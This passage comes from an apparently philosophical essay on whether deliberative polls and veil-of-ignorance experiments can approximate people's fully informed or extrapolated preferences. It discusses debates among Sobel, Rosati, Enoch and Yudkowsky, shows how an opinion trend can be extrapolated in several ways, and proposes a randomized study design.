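A physicist who could only reach one hundredth of atmospheric pressure would still have good reason to trust the prediction of 0.64 seconds. A pressure gauge shows how close the tube is to a vacuum without reference to the feather, so the physicist knows which changes are improvements. The theory of air resistance implies that removing air always shortens the fall, and that the effect shrinks steadily towards zero. The feather also takes the same time whether the pump removed the air all at once or in stages.

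Researchers have no way to measure how close participants are to idealized conditions. A factual quiz comes closest, but someone has to choose the questions, and no score corresponds to knowing everything relevant. Researchers also have no theory of how much each remaining imperfection distorts what people say. And if the order in which people hear arguments affects their conclusions (path dependence), two groups with the same information may reach different opinions.

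Scientists may not meet this standard themselves. *Deidealization* argues, using examples from economics, that scientists cannot easily reverse the idealizations in their models. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers have described this process in too idealized a way, and that scientists can justify drawing conclusions from a model without undoing all its simplifications. On this view, Frohlich and Oppenheimer need not build a perfect original position, but they would still need some reason to think that the remaining differences do not change the answer.

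### Where a trend could lead

Suppose 60 percent of people support a policy at first, 50 percent after one day of deliberation and 44 percent after two days. Support fell by 10 points and then by 6, so it seems to be settling. The table continues this invented series in four ways, all of which fit the first three figures exactly.

| What happens next | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 10 | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
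| Each fall is 60 percent as large as the one before | 40% | 38% | 35% | 35% |
| Each fall is 4 points smaller than the one before, until support stops falling | 42% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| People reach the counterarguments on day 4, and support recovers | 42% | 44% | 60% | 60% |
| The fall on day *n* is 30/(2*n* + 1) points | 40% | 36% | 25% | 0% |

If researchers knew that opinion followed the first pattern, they could calculate the end point as

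60 − 10/(1 − 0.6) = 35

but nothing in the first three figures favours this pattern over the others. Even the fact that the falls are getting smaller does not show that support will settle. In the last row they get smaller every day, yet support runs out in the eighth week.

A third day would hardly help, because the four patterns then predict support of either 40 or 42 percent, and a sample of 200 people has a margin of error of about 7 points at that level. Most deliberative polls also measure opinion only twice, so they cannot show whether opinion change is slowing.

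Luskin and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by relying on the direction of a change instead of its size. In every row except the third, a better-informed public does like the policy less. Real trends can also fail to continue, as the early Texas shift against electricity competition did.

Support for maximizing average income also reversed direction in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sessions, rising while participants studied the rules alone and falling during the group discussion. Someone who had stopped the experiment before the discussion might have predicted that support for this rule, the closest to Harsanyi's, would keep rising.

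Whether the later figure is better depends on which stage brought participants closer to the ideal. A supporter of Harsanyi could say that private study brought them closer and that the discussion then added pressure to agree. Frohlich and Oppenheimer would say the discussion brought them closer, because they think one person cannot appreciate other people's values and experiences well enough to reason on their behalf. We can't resolve this disagreement from the rankings alone, because we have to decide what counts as an improvement before we can treat the trend as evidence.

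### Is there anything at the end of the trend?

Some philosophers doubt that a fully informed self is possible. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that it is unworkable to base a person's good on what they would want with full information, and Connie Rosati made a similar case in 1995. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarizes their shared objection. To compare all the lives open to them, people would have to know how each life feels to someone living it. That would mean taking up conflicting points of view at the same time, which nobody can do. Living the lives one after another would not solve the problem, because memories of the earlier lives would affect how the later ones felt.

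In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) explains the difficulty by comparing the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream flavour. Trying liquorice does not change a person's tastes, so they can easily compare it with peach. But someone choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of resolute obtuseness is choosing which feelings to develop. A person who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no stable personality with which to prefer one of them.

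Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine. He adds that the objection applies to complete information and might not apply to an account based on everything a person is *capable* of knowing. This seems right, and such an account is also closer to something a poll could approximate. But it doesn't remove Don Loeb's more practical worry, also from 1995, that learning enough might take lifetimes and that people's judgments could keep changing as they learned more.

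Rosati's other objection is that a person's fully informed self may lack authority over her. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely tells her friends their faults. Her fully informed self would have to understand how the friends feel, which takes empathy. If she has no empathy herself, she may not care what her empathetic self wants. Shemmer reports that Rosati was unsure how strong the objection is, since we can give weight to an informed point of view as long as it addresses the concerns that made us look for it.

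Rosati also argued that these accounts identify people with their current motives, and so cannot help them decide what kind of person to become. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that people's motives include their ideals. Yudkowsky could give a similar answer, because his proposal takes account of who people wish they were. Deliberative polls leave out this condition, and the omission is more serious because no other part of the proposal does as much to explain why anyone should defer to the result.

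Shemmer gives an example in which even a well-defined informed self might be a poor guide. A person's informed self converts to a religion, though the evidence only allows conversion and does not require it, and then wants the original person to convert too. Shemmer thinks such advice counts only if the informed self could in principle justify it to that person, or to someone they have good reason to trust. The example also suggests that full information can leave open more than one reasonable conclusion.

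Somebody also has to choose a procedure for idealizing people. A person who studies economics for a year and then nurses the sick for a year might end up with different values than if they had done these in the reverse order. More facts will not settle how much weight to give a general principle when it conflicts with a strong feeling about a case. People could use whatever procedure they favour now, but they disagree about which is best and may be mistaken. Choosing the procedure their idealized selves would favour is circular, because they would already need a procedure for idealizing themselves to find out which one that is. Approving of a procedure after going through it does not show that it was a good one, since successful indoctrination also leaves people glad they went through it.

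One could reasonably reply that the procedures need not agree about everything. Most sensible ones might reject the same disasters even if they disagree about what would be best. Yudkowsky treats uncertainty similarly. He imagines an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will greatly value cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

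Philosophers also disagree about why anyone should idealize people's desires. David Enoch argued in 2005 that it makes sense to charge a watch's battery only because the correct time does not depend on the watch. But if people's idealized desires *make* things good for them, there is no independent fact for the idealization to get right. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they would be choosing. He compares this to a careful ice-cream tasting, in which people cleanse their palates, start equally hungry and try the flavours in different orders. Enoch was not persuaded, and titled his response *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

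Sobel's answer gives experimenters something to aim for. They can check whether participants understand the options better and vary the order of the arguments. But averaging over different orders reveals a person's preference only if they have one that the order was obscuring. Suppose people who hear about costs first end up strongly against a policy, and people who hear about fairness first end up strongly for it. The average would be close to neutral, even though hardly anyone's considered opinion was.

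### What a proxy can and can't test

An experiment is most useful against claims that one good counterexample can defeat. If two balanced teams of organizers got clearly different results, that would disprove the claim that organizers make no difference as long as they are balanced. The Pennsylvania poll, which was well run, drove the parties apart on visas for low-skilled workers, which is a problem for the claim that informed people converge. A defender could say that the parties would come together after more learning, but this poll doesn't support that prediction. The prediction would be hard to defend if longer events widened the gap further.

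These methods can give modest support to claims about particular questions over what Yudkowsky called short distance, where people would readily agree once someone explained. If people permanently drop an opinion after learning a fact, and this happens under different organizers, the opinion probably depended on a mistake. The simplest case is Fred, who asks for the wrong box because he is mistaken about what is in it. Such changes are better evidence of what people would stop wanting than of what they would want instead. An opinion that people keep in every version of a deliberative event is a good candidate for part of their extrapolated volition, although it might also be one they refuse to reconsider.

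No proxy can establish what the end point is, because every real study stops before reaching it, and the patterns in the table can look alike at that stage. A proxy also can't establish that people ought to follow their idealized selves. Norlin calls it an empirical question whether ordinary people would *care* what their informed selves wanted, and a survey could ask them. Their answers wouldn't settle whether they ought to follow those selves, though, since a person might care about bad advice or ignore good advice.

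### A study that would test more

The most informative study would take one issue and randomly vary the order of information, the length of the event and the organizers. For example, two orders, three lengths and two organizers would make 12 versions. With 10 groups of 12 people in each version, the study would need 1,440 participants, almost three times as many as America in One Room.

Half of the participants would hear about a policy's costs before its fairness, and the other half would hear the same material in the reverse order. The events would last one, three or nine days. People who can spare nine days may differ from those who can spare only one, so the researchers should recruit everyone for nine days and then choose at random who finishes early. The two organizers would each appoint advisers, write a briefing and pick experts without seeing the other's choices. All participants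 would answer the same questionnaire, and a control group that did not attend would answer it on the same dates.

Such a study would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9-point gap between organizers, if support is near 50 percent and opinions within each group end up slightly correlated (0.05). Detecting a change in that gap with the length of the event would be much harder. The gap would have to grow or shrink by more than 20 points between the shortest and longest events for the same chance of detection. Adjusting for people's starting opinions would lower both figures, but a convincing test of convergence might still need several thousand people.

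The most encouraging result would be that the two organizers' groups started with different opinions and converged as the events got longer, whatever order they heard the arguments in. This would be the closest parallel to the feather's falling time approaching 0.64 seconds. If the groups instead moved further apart with time, it would be misleading to speak of *the* informed opinion on that issue. If all the groups reversed direction between the third day and the ninth, researchers would have to reconsider what they had inferred from weekend polls.

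In the New Haven experiment, participants who discussed the airport and tax sharing in opposite orders ended up with almost the same views on tax sharing. This is slight evidence that the order of discussion doesn't much affect people's conclusions. But the order of arguments about a single topic is more likely to matter than the order of two separate topics, since the first argument people hear can affect how they interpret the next.

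The study could also test Yudkowsky's short distance directly. After the last event, the researchers would explain the participants' conclusions and main reasons to a random half of the control group, and give the other half an unrelated text of the same length. If the people who read the explanation mostly came to agree, the participants had probably reached conclusions that others would accept without nine days of study. If they did not, the distance might be longer than it seemed, or the participants might have been following their own group. To distinguish these two possibilities, the researchers could put some participants into new groups six months later and ask them again.

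A similar design would work for veil-of-ignorance experiments. Researchers could randomly vary how much people stand to lose, whether they know the odds and whether they discuss the choice first. They should measure the effect of each change separately, because Rawls would consider hiding the odds an improvement, but Harsanyi would not.
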